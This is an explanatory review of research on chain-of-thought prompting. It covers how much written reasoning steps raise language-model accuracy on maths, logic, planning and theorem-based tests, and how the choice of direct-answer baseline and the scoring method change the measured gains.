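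The same paper also tested worked examples from a different subject. Everyday reasoning examples from CommonsenseQA raised the score on AQUA-RAT, an algebra test, from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% for matching algebra examples. Both CommonsenseQA and AQUA-RAT are multiple-choice. On MultiArith, which isn't, the same everyday examples gave only 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for matching ones. Much of what a model learns from worked examples seems to be the answer format and the habit of reasoning before answering, since examples about everyday life can't have taught it algebra.

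### Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle from planning research, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement by moving one block at a time. The rules fit into a short paragraph, so the problems are as self-contained as word problems. Researchers can control the difficulty by adding blocks, and a program can check every plan.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested whether worked examples can teach GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a general method for such problems. The prompts ranged from general advice to demonstrations for one narrow kind of problem. The researchers tried each prompt on the range of problems it was written for, then tried all the prompts on a single subclass. A chain of thought made a meaningful difference only on the narrowest sets of problems. An ordinary planning program, Fast Downward, solved every problem.

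Missing knowledge can't explain this, because a puzzle's rules are all a solver needs to know. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models increasingly lose track of where the blocks are while carrying out a plan. It also argues that a chain of thought encourages a single line of reasoning, whereas planning often requires exploring several paths and backing out of bad ones. Wei and colleagues had seen a milder form of this weakness. When their examples showed how to join the last letters of two names, PaLM scored 94.8% on three names but 63.0% on four.

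A scaffold therefore won't necessarily help just because a problem is self-contained. The model also has to be able to carry out the method, and a few examples don't guarantee that it will on problems longer than the ones it has seen.

### 1,218 comparisons

By 2024, enough studies had compared chains of thought with direct answers to pool their results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, started from 4,642 papers at three conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 110 that ran both kinds of prompt with the same model on the same test, which gave 1,218 comparisons. They excluded scaffolds that call the model several times, such as majority voting, as well as tools and models finetuned to write reasoning.

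Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three groups, accuracy averaged 56.9% with a chain of thought and 45.5% without. Across all the other groups, it averaged 56.8% with and 56.1% without. Some of the largest gains in those other groups also came from tasks that require logic or arithmetic despite being classified elsewhere, such as a BIG-Bench Hard navigation task that mostly involves counting steps.

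Published results can be biased towards methods that work, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average accuracies when the prompt contained an instruction and no examples:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
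| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers tasks such as reading comprehension and solving murder mysteries, which require inference but have no agreed formal rules. Adding worked examples sometimes changed the size of a gain, but largely the same tests benefited. Four common instructions gave similar results on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so wording mattered less than in Kojima and colleagues' experiments.

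The average gain for mathematics is probably too low. It covers four tests, and on one of them, the graduate-level science quiz GPQA, every model scored between 18% and 29% with either prompt, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. With a chain of thought, Llama 2 scored 28.3% and GPT-4o 23.7%, so the scores probably reflect a fault in the set-up more than the models' ability. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points. GPQA is also the only one of the four tests that needs specialist knowledge, but its zero gain isn't evidence that missing knowledge limits what scaffolds can do, because the scores are no better than guessing.

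Small models also gained in these experiments, contrary to the earlier finding. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral rose from 10.2% to 59.2%. In 2022, the score of a PaLM model of about the same size had dropped slightly. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now train models heavily on step-by-step reasoning, which is the most likely explanation. The 2022 threshold therefore depended on the models' training as well as their size.

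### Equals signs in MMLU

MMLU mixes mathematical and non-mathematical questions, so researchers can look for the source of a gain within one test. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts which questions benefit, and the best they found was whether an equals sign appears in the question or the model's response. They applied it to MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

According to the abstract, direct answers do almost as well as a chain of thought unless there is an equals sign, but the detailed MMLU figures vary between models. Questions with an equals sign made up about a tenth of the test, and their share of the gain from chain of thought ranged from 10% (Llama 2) to 100% (Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters), with most models between 45% and 80%. GPT-4o gained 4.2 points in total, of which 2.4 came from the 10.3% of questions with an equals sign. That is a gain of roughly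 23 points on those questions and 2 points on the rest.

The pattern is much clearer on MMLU Pro, where GPT-4o gained 17.7 points. Of these, 17.1 came from questions with an equals sign, which made up 44% of the total. For 12 of the 14 models, at least 80% of the gain came from such questions.

However, an equals sign shows only that a question involves calculation, not that it is self-contained. A chemistry question often needs a formula that isn't stated, and then some algebra. On the chemistry questions in MMLU Pro, a scaffold raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score from 40.5% to 64.0%, almost the same gain as on the maths questions (44.5% to 68.3%). Scaffolds can evidently help a great deal on questions that need specialist knowledge, presumably when the model stores that knowledge but has trouble with the working. Sprague and colleagues' results divide tasks by whether they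 involve formal steps, not by whether they are self-contained or based on theorems.

### Planning, execution and a solver

To find out why written steps help with formal problems, Sprague and colleagues split the work into planning and execution. Planning means turning the question into a formal description, and execution means computing the answer from it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

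They compared direct answers and ordinary chains of thought with three ways of using a plan, which was a Python program for maths problems and a set of formal statements for logic puzzles. After writing the plan, the model either answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or handed it to outside software. The software was a Python interpreter for maths (the approach known as program of thoughts) and the automated theorem prover Z3 for logic. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy. GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO are logic tests.

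| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deductive) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then outside software | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

On the two maths tests, writing a plan helped only a little unless the model also carried it out in writing. Most of the benefit of a chain of thought on these tests comes from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results. The success of the Python programs confirms that the model could often identify what to compute, but it couldn't compute it without writing out the steps.

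Using larger numbers cut the chain-of-thought score from 94.2% to 52.2%, although the problems needed no new facts or methods. Running the plans in Python recovered 18 of the 42 lost percentage points, so the lack of a calculator limited the gain from the scaffold.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver. Their detailed results support calling it poor on GSM8K-Hard and the deductive ContextHub puzzles, where the solver did better with all four models. On the original GSM8K, chain of thought was slightly better for three of the four, and on FOLIO it was better for all of them. Solvers execute plans reliably, but the model must first translate the problem into a format the solver can run. On FOLIO, a quarter of GPT-4o mini's plans failed to run, as did nearly half of Mistral's, and the researchers replaced failed logic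 plans with a random guess.

### When written reasoning lowers the score

A chain of thought lowers scores on some tasks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, worked reasoning cut GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues also saw a drop on that test and read some of the answers. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, which would be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Each step was true, but the extra one led the model away from the best option. On arithmetic, too, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued and changed it to a wrong one.

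Sprague and colleagues found several larger drops. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from different passages, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. On the MuSR puzzles about assigning people to teams, the same instruction lowered the small Phi-3 model's score from 61.6% to 47.2% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.2% to 80.4%.

Reasoning models have related problems, although studies of them usually compare more reasoning with less. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first intuition. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers, and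 accuracy peaked at a moderate length. Capping the length reduced the failures, so at least part of the harm seems to come from the reasoning itself, though harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

A zero or negative gain from a reasoning prompt is not reliable evidence that the model lacks the knowledge a task needs, because the model may only need an example of how to do it. On the team puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 65.2% with only an instruction to reason, slightly below its direct score of 66.8%. With one worked example in each prompt, it scored 89.2% with reasoning and 63.6% without. Sprague and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles' complicated final step, which is hard to follow from the instructions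 and clearer in an example.

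## How the choice of baseline changes the measured gain

The gain is the score with a scaffold minus the direct-answer score, or baseline, so a change in the baseline changes the gain. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems with a chain of thought and 40% without one, a gain of 50 points. If the model writes out its reasoning on half of the problems even when prompted for a bare answer, its baseline rises to about 65%, halfway between 40% and 90%. The gain drops to 25 points, although the chain of thought helps as much as before.

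Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, 2026) looked at 20 published comparisons that had a direct-answer baseline. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before the "direct" answer. They then measured how much difference this makes.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters each. They added six larger models and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, and every prompt asked for the final answer in a box. Each model answered in three ways:

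- With a chain of thought, after the sentence "Let's think step by step."
- With a requested direct answer. The prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- With a forced direct answer. The prompt made the same request, but the researchers' software also wrote the opening of the box into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which is only a few words.

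Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a score, so the researchers ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged each model's gain across them.

Solving one MATH-500 problem means finding what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. Asked for only the final answer, a Qwen model explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then gave 3/2, using 84 tokens in total. When the software started the answer box for it, the same model filled in 10 × 3/2 instead of the correct 3/2. With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and got 3/2.

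### Models that show their working anyway

Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The share on GSM8K ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer need not contain reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. The researchers therefore had another language model read 2,525 of the requested answers, and two people labelled 150 of the same answers as a check. At most 1% of the short answers contained a step towards the solution, compared with 68% of the long ones on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Multiplying these percentages by the share of long answers on each test gives an estimate of how many "direct" answers contained reasoning: somewhat more than a quarter on the two maths tests and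 about a seventh on BIG-Bench Hard.

This reasoning raised the baseline score. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, the requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with a chain of thought.

How often a model reasons without being asked depends on the exact wording of the prompt. On GSM8K, every requested answer was long when the prompt didn't mention showing working, and a third were still long when it forbade working under any circumstances. Scores for forced answers varied much less, from 22.8% to 25.1% across the six wordings tested.

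Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found much the same with a mostly different set of models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With the models' thinking mode off or at its lowest setting, 99.7% of replies on GSM8K and MATH contained explicit reasoning. Telling the models to answer without reasoning cut this to 62%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off completely.

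The problem is worst on open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it judged whether a proposed answer was correct, 10.5% of the time when it chose from options, and never when it had to produce the number itself. Most maths tests, where scaffolds have shown the largest gains, are open-ended.

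### Which of two models gains more?

Because some models reason more than others without being asked, their ranking by gain depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models against the requested baseline and then against the forced one. The model with the larger gain changed in about a fifth of the pairs (20% for GSM8K, 21% for MATH-500, 18% for BIG-Bench Hard). Ordinary variation between prompts can't explain this, because 92–96% of pairs kept the same order between two random templates under the same baseline. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

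The choice of baseline also affects the older finding that larger models gain more. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models that differed only in size. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven of the eight series against the requested baseline but in only four against the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, gains rose with size in six series against the requested baseline and in all eight against the forced one.

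The distortion went in one direction when models were compared by general ability rather than size. A model that scored 10 points higher than another on MATH-500 with forced answers tended to gain about 11 points more from a chain of thought. When requested answers were used throughout, a 10-point lead came with only about 0.3 points of extra gain. The requested baseline therefore hides much of the advantage that stronger models get from written steps.

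The choice of baseline reversed the measured effect of five-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows five solved questions before the real one. On GSM8K, adding examples that contained only final answers lowered the average score by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points in the forced baseline. The examples led the models to reply with only an answer, and the share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, the models therefore skipped reasoning they would otherwise have done. Forced answers already left no room for reasoning, so the examples could not reduce it.

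### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as those with a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced ones, then the requested accuracy is

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

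and the gain against the requested baseline is

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

The model's gain is only 1 − w times its forced gain, because it has already used written steps on a share w of the questions. Computing w requires only the lengths of the answers.

Qwen4-Max is a good test, since it was the most accurate of the 36 models on both maths tests. The researchers ran it on the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, under eight templates. It gained 16.0 points against forced answers and 2.7 points against requested ones. It gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for only the final answer, so the formula predicts a requested gain of

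16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points,

which lies within the 95% interval for the measured gain (1.5 to 3.9 points). Someone who saw only the 2.7 would conclude that written steps hardly matter to this model. In fact it needed them on many problems and was already writing them.

For the 29 open-weight models, the correction worked well on MATH-500 and less well elsewhere. On MATH-500, ranking by forced gain ordered 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently from ranking by requested gain, and using the corrected gain reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. The formula's assumptions hold only roughly. In the median model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed just under half of the gap between forced accuracy and chain-of-thought accuracy.

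The correction failed completely on HotpotQA, which the researchers had held back until they finished their other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages included in the prompt. A chain of thought added little (a median of 0.7 points), and the baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs. Many of the answers are long names, so a reply can run past 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of replies that long contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because most of the replies with reasoning were shorter than that.

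The forced baseline also has faults, because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. One of the Qwen models almost never wrote out its working when asked for only the answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked this way and 50.7% when forced. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, starting the reply lowered the average accuracy of four models on GSM8K and MATH from 83.8% to 32.8%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counted only the first answer even if the model later corrected it. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is right for every purpose, and that studies should report how they obtained the direct answers and how many of them were long.

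### Correct answers that the scoring misses

A baseline score can also be too low because the marking program misses correct answers. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that widely used software for scoring GSM8K took the last number in a reply as the answer. But models given only an instruction to reason step by step often put the answer in a box and then wrote more. Worked examples seemed to help because they taught the models a format that the software could read. When the researchers scored the boxed answer instead, the instruction alone did better than the worked examples.

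Ariel and colleagues found a more extreme case in a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters. When asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, the model usually gave one without the box that strict scoring requires. Its accuracy was 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% when answers outside the box also counted. The gain from a chain of thought was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 points under the looser scoring.

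Faulty scoring can also lower a scaffold's result. One scaffold has the model write three practice questions with answers before it answers the real question. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found that a model using this scaffold scored 53.0% when their program read the last answer in the reply and 22.5% when it read the first, which usually belonged to a practice question.

### What prompts add to models that already reason

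In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking a model to reason step by step still helps. They ran each question 25 times and compared a step-by-step prompt with two baselines: a request for the answer alone, and the question with no instruction. In models not designed for reasoning, the prompt generally raised average accuracy slightly, but it also made answers more variable, so a model sometimes got a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Many recent models reasoned without being asked, and for these the prompt made little difference. In reasoning models the gains were marginal at best, while the time and tokens per answer rose significantly.

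Preet and colleagues at IBM reached a similar result with more prompts. They compared eight prompts on ten multiple-choice tests, which had about 4,300 questions in all and covered subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. The table shows average accuracy for eight models with no reasoning mode switched on and for four reasoning models.

| Prompt | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
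| Direct answer | 48.3 | 70.8 |
| "Let me think step by step" | 52.7 | 70.7 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 52.9 | 70.3 |
| Practice questions first | 53.0 | 70.5 |
| Background document first | 47.2 | 67.9 |

Prompts that asked for reasoning added 3.9 to 4.7 points in the ordinary models, and the differences between these prompts were not statistically significant. None of them helped the reasoning models. Having the reasoning models write their own background document before answering lowered their score by 3.0 points, probably because the document can contain errors that the model then relies on.

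This study asked its models to answer directly, but some replies may still have contained working. That probably matters less here than on maths tests. When Lei and colleagues gave their models strict instructions to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, only 5.4% of replies contained any. The small gains also fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help mainly on maths and logic, since most of the ten tests cover other subjects.

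In at least one model, switching on built-in reasoning raised the score more than any prompt did. GPT-5.4's score rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Preet and colleagues checked that neither model used its separate reasoning channel when reasoning was off, but that check doesn't cover steps written in the visible reply. Claude's gain may have been small because it didn't need the steps, or because it was already writing some of them.

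*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares worked examples from the GSM8K dataset with much lighter prompts on that benchmark. It tests three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Mathstral, which was built for mathematical reasoning. The last column gives the best score with 1 to 16 worked examples.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples (best) |
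|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The sentence raised the scores of the first two models by 2.3 points each, compared with 30 points for GPT-3 in 2022. Mathstral did much worse when given worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that can already reason in its own way. Examples that Mathstral had written itself lowered its score far less.

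Llama still gained 14 points from the sentence, and one of its replies suggests why. The problem asks how much water there is in a mixture of 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water and 15 litres of one that is three-fifths water. The answer is 6 + 9 = 15 litres. Given only the question, Llama opened with "16 liters", worked out the correct 15, then changed its answer back to 16. Mathstral wrote the steps first and got it right. Llama also reasoned without being asked, but only after it had given an answer, and Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning placed after the answer doesn't help.

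These results come from small models on an easy test, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern for worked examples with models of up to 72 billion parameters and on the harder MATH problems. After they corrected the scoring, adding examples rarely gave better results than a plain instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests the models mostly ignored them. Older models such as Llama 2 did benefit from examples.

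The main evidence on the other side comes from *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested early open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on six maths tests. Prompts for a chain of thought raised accuracy in 72% of cases. With five worked examples, for instance, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 35.3% to 72.1% on MATH. But that baseline is suspiciously low, since a version with only 8 billion parameters scored 64.3% on the same questions without any prompt. Given only the question, these models sometimes wrote almost no reasoning and sometimes got stuck reconsidering their work. On the 2024 AIME, worked examples cut the number of times the 32-billion-parameter model reconsidered its work from an average of 414 per problem to fewer than three, and its score rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The prompts seem to have corrected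 a fault in these models' default reasoning that newer reasoning models may not share.

### Reading older gains

A small gain can mean that written steps don't help with the task, as on HotpotQA, where a chain of thought added almost nothing even against forced answers. It can also mean that the model was already writing steps, as with Qwen4-Max on MATH-500. The requested gains in these two cases differ by only a couple of points, so telling them apart requires a forced baseline, or at least a count of long answers. A third possibility is that there is little left to improve. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen4-Max got 90.2% right with forced answers, so no scaffold could have added more than 9.8 points.

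The large gains reported in 2022 are probably close to the full effect of written steps, because the direct prompts discouraged reasoning. Wei and colleagues' direct prompts included examples that gave only the answers, which nearly eliminates unrequested reasoning even in today's models, and Kojima and colleagues ended theirs with a cue such as "The answer is". Sprague and colleagues' average gains for newer models also look fairly reliable, because they were similar in size when the direct prompts included answer-only examples. But when a study only asked a recent model for its answer, the model may have reasoned anyway, so the reported gain is better read as the prompt's improvement on the model's usual behaviour than as the full effect of written steps.

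This problem will probably grow. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a researcher can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by writing the start of the model's reply.

A small gain from a reasoning scaffold on a theorem-based test is weak evidence that the model lacks the theorem. The model may have already recalled and applied the theorem in its "direct" answer, leaving little for the scaffold to improve. To rule this out, a study needs a baseline in which the model actually answers without working through the problem. The experiments on TheoremQA, the best-known test of this kind, had no direct-answer baseline.

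## Prompt comparisons on tests that require theorems

TheoremQA, the source of the Brownian motion problem, tests whether language models can apply university-level theorems. Chen and colleagues built it in 2023 from 800 questions on 354 theorems. Of these questions, 442 are in mathematics, and the rest are in computer science and electrical engineering, physics, and finance.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list subfields of each subject and then university-level theorems in each subfield. Specialists with master's degrees or doctorates corrected and extended the list, which came to about 400 theorems. Nine specialists then searched websites and books for questions on these theorems or wrote their own. Chen and colleagues encouraged them to alter published questions, because a model might have seen the originals in training. The specialists also changed questions whose answers a program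 could not easily mark. If the answer was a matrix, for example, the new question asked for its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

In one question, the solver is told to use Stokes' theorem to integrate the curl of the vector field F = (z², −3xy, x³y³) over the part of the dome z = 5 − x² − y² above z = 1. By the theorem, this integral equals the integral of F along the dome's edge, a circle of radius 2 at height 1. Since z doesn't change along the circle, the third component of F contributes nothing. Substituting x = 2 cos t and y = 2 sin t leaves −2 sin t − 24 cos² t sin t to integrate over one full turn. Both terms integrate to zero, so the answer is 0. The theorem replaces a hard integral with an easier one, but the solver still has to find the edge, write a formula for it and integrate.

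Four undergraduates who had taken the relevant courses provided a rough human benchmark. They tried 20 of the questions with 24 hours and internet access, and got 12, 15, 18 and 19 right, an average of 80%.

### Levels without gains

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models with two scaffolds, chain of thought and program of thoughts. In program of thoughts, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of six of these models got right.

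| Model | Chain of thought | Program of thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude v1 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| ChatGPT | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4 | 43.8 | 52.4 |

With a chain of thought, the five open models scored between 10.7% and 13.5%, while guessing scored 10.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the open models because guessing gets only true-or-false and multiple-choice questions right. Alpaca, the best of the open models, solved 11.1% of the questions with whole-number answers and 6.9% of those with decimal answers. It lost most of this advantage on the true-or-false questions, where it scored 45.7% and guessing scored 65.5%.

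Both scaffolds make the model work in steps, and Chen and colleagues did not test any model with direct answers, so their results don't show how much a chain of thought raised scores. The need for theorems alone may not explain GPT-4's drop from 92% on GSM8K to 43.8% on TheoremQA, since TheoremQA's questions are also longer and harder.

Comparing the two scaffolds is more informative, since it isolates roughly what a computer adds. Running programs raised GPT-4's score from 36.7% to 50.7% on questions with decimal answers, from 40.3% to 44.4% on those with whole-number answers, and not at all on multiple-choice questions. Its score rose from 30.5% to 45.8% in physics but barely changed in computer science and electrical engineering. A model also has to write programs that run. About 92% of GPT-4's did, compared with 60% of Claude's and 40% of StarChat's, which helps explain why programs did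 little to improve those two models' scores.

### Unknown theorems, misused theorems and slips

Chen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Alpaca into their three kinds of error: unknown theorem, wrong formula and miscalculation. Almost half of GPT-4's errors were minor miscalculations. Alpaca's errors came mainly from not knowing the theorem.

These proportions suggest roughly how much accurate calculation could add. GPT-4 missed 56.2% of the questions with a chain of thought. If half of those errors were slips, perfect calculation would have raised its score from 43.8% to about 72%. To gain the remaining 28 points, the model would have to know the theorems better or use them better. Running programs added only 8.6 points, partly because a program can also contain a wrong formula.

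It is often hard to tell from a written solution whether a model knows a theorem. One TheoremQA question asks for the orthogonal projection of the vector (9, 0, 0, 0) onto the subspace spanned by u = (2, 2, 1, 0) and w = (−2, 2, 0, 1), meaning the point of the subspace closest to that vector. In the solution that Chen and colleagues print, GPT-4 projects the vector onto u and w separately and adds the results, which gives the correct answer, (8, 0, 2, −2). But it justifies this method with the rule that the projection onto a subspace is the sum of the projections onto the vectors that span it, which is true only if those vectors are perpendicular. u and w are perpendicular, since u · w = −4 + 4 = 0, but GPT-4 never checks this. The same rule applied to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which span the whole plane, would move the vector (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), although it should stay where it is. GPT-4 still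 got the mark, so even a correct answer on such a test can hide a faulty version of a theorem.

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that GPT-4 failed under two different prompts, although it could write the required formula. The problem asks for the ratio of the energy a black body (an idealised glowing object) gives off at 450 nanometres to the energy it gives off at 700 nanometres, when its temperature is 298 kelvin. Planck's radiation formula gives a ratio of about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When the prompt also asked for a Python program, GPT-4 put one of the wavelengths on the wrong side of the fraction, so Python's arithmetic was accurate but the answer came out at about 4 × 10³³.

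### Scaffolds on MATH and university science

SciBench contains 869 problems from ten university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested several models with prompts to reason step by step, worked examples, and prompts to use Python or the Wolfram language. The best average score, 43.22% on the problems without pictures, came from combining step-by-step reasoning with outside software. No strategy was significantly better than the others overall.

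To explain this, they listed ten problem-solving skills with the help of human annotators, then had a language model decide which skill each wrong solution lacked. A chain of thought significantly improved calculation but did less for the other skills. Prompts to use software sometimes weakened other skills, as in the Planck example, and worked examples did not help consistently. These findings are tentative because they depend on a language model's judgement, but they agree with Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that a chain of thought mostly helps with carrying out calculations.

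In the 2021 MATH experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models scored lower when they wrote a solution before the answer, but higher when the prompt included part of a correct solution. Training on full solutions also raised accuracy by 10% in relative terms, compared with training on questions and answers alone. The models could use correct steps that a person had written but could not yet write useful ones themselves. Without hints, no model scored above 6.9%, so training on solutions added less than one percentage point.

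Extra training on maths problems nearly made up for a large difference in model size. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on over 5 million generated exercises and 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, an educational website. After finetuning on MATH, it scored 5.4%. A finetuned GPT-3 model 130 times its size, which had not been trained on these problems, scored 5.6%.

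### Self-Discover

*SELF-DISCOVER* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) is a scaffold in which the model writes its own plan. The prompt lists 39 general pieces of advice, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The model picks the useful ones, rewrites them for the task and turns them into a plan in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. It then fills in the fields to solve the problem. The model makes one plan for each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, but one for each problem in MATH.

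Unlike the TheoremQA experiments, this study included direct answers. The MATH scores come from a sample of 200 problems.

| Prompt | PaLM 2-L, BIG-Bench Hard | PaLM 2-L, MATH | GPT-4, BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-4, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56 | 45 | 58 | 70.5 |
| Chain of thought | 60 | 42 | 75 | 71 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 61 | 49 | 73 | 70 |
| Self-Discover | 67 | 50.5 | 81 | 73 |

With GPT-4, Self-Discover gained 23 points on BIG-Bench Hard but only 2.5 points on MATH, or five more problems out of 200. The small gain on MATH is weak evidence that scaffolds do little for harder mathematics, because GPT-4's baseline there is suspiciously high. Chen and colleagues put the best published result on the whole test at around 50% in 2023, so a version of GPT-4 from late that year is unlikely to have solved 70.5% of these problems without writing anything down. It probably showed its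 working even in its "direct" answers, as many of the models in Ariel and colleagues' experiments did, in which case the true gain from written steps was much larger.

With Self-Discover, PaLM 2-L improved most on the world-knowledge tasks, one of four groups in BIG-Bench Hard. On a task about sport, it scored 44% with direct answers, 47% with a chain of thought and 89% with Self-Discover. This counts against the simple claim that scaffolds help most on self-contained problems. If the need for stored facts limited a scaffold's effect, the world-knowledge tasks should have gained least.

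The result is compatible with the narrower claim that a scaffold cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. A large model has probably read a great deal about famous athletes, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a plan with several different kinds of step brings in facts that a single chain of thought may overlook. The plan contained only general advice, so it could not have supplied those facts itself. As with the chemistry questions in MMLU Pro, a scaffold can help on a task that needs knowledge if the model already stores it.

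Scores on individual tasks do not all follow the group average. On film recommendation, another world-knowledge task, PaLM 2-L scored 83% with direct answers and only 66% with Self-Discover. The plan also lowered scores on several algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 scored 92% on multi-step arithmetic with an ordinary chain of thought but 70% with Self-Discover. On keeping track of seven shuffled objects, it scored 80% and 68%, respectively.

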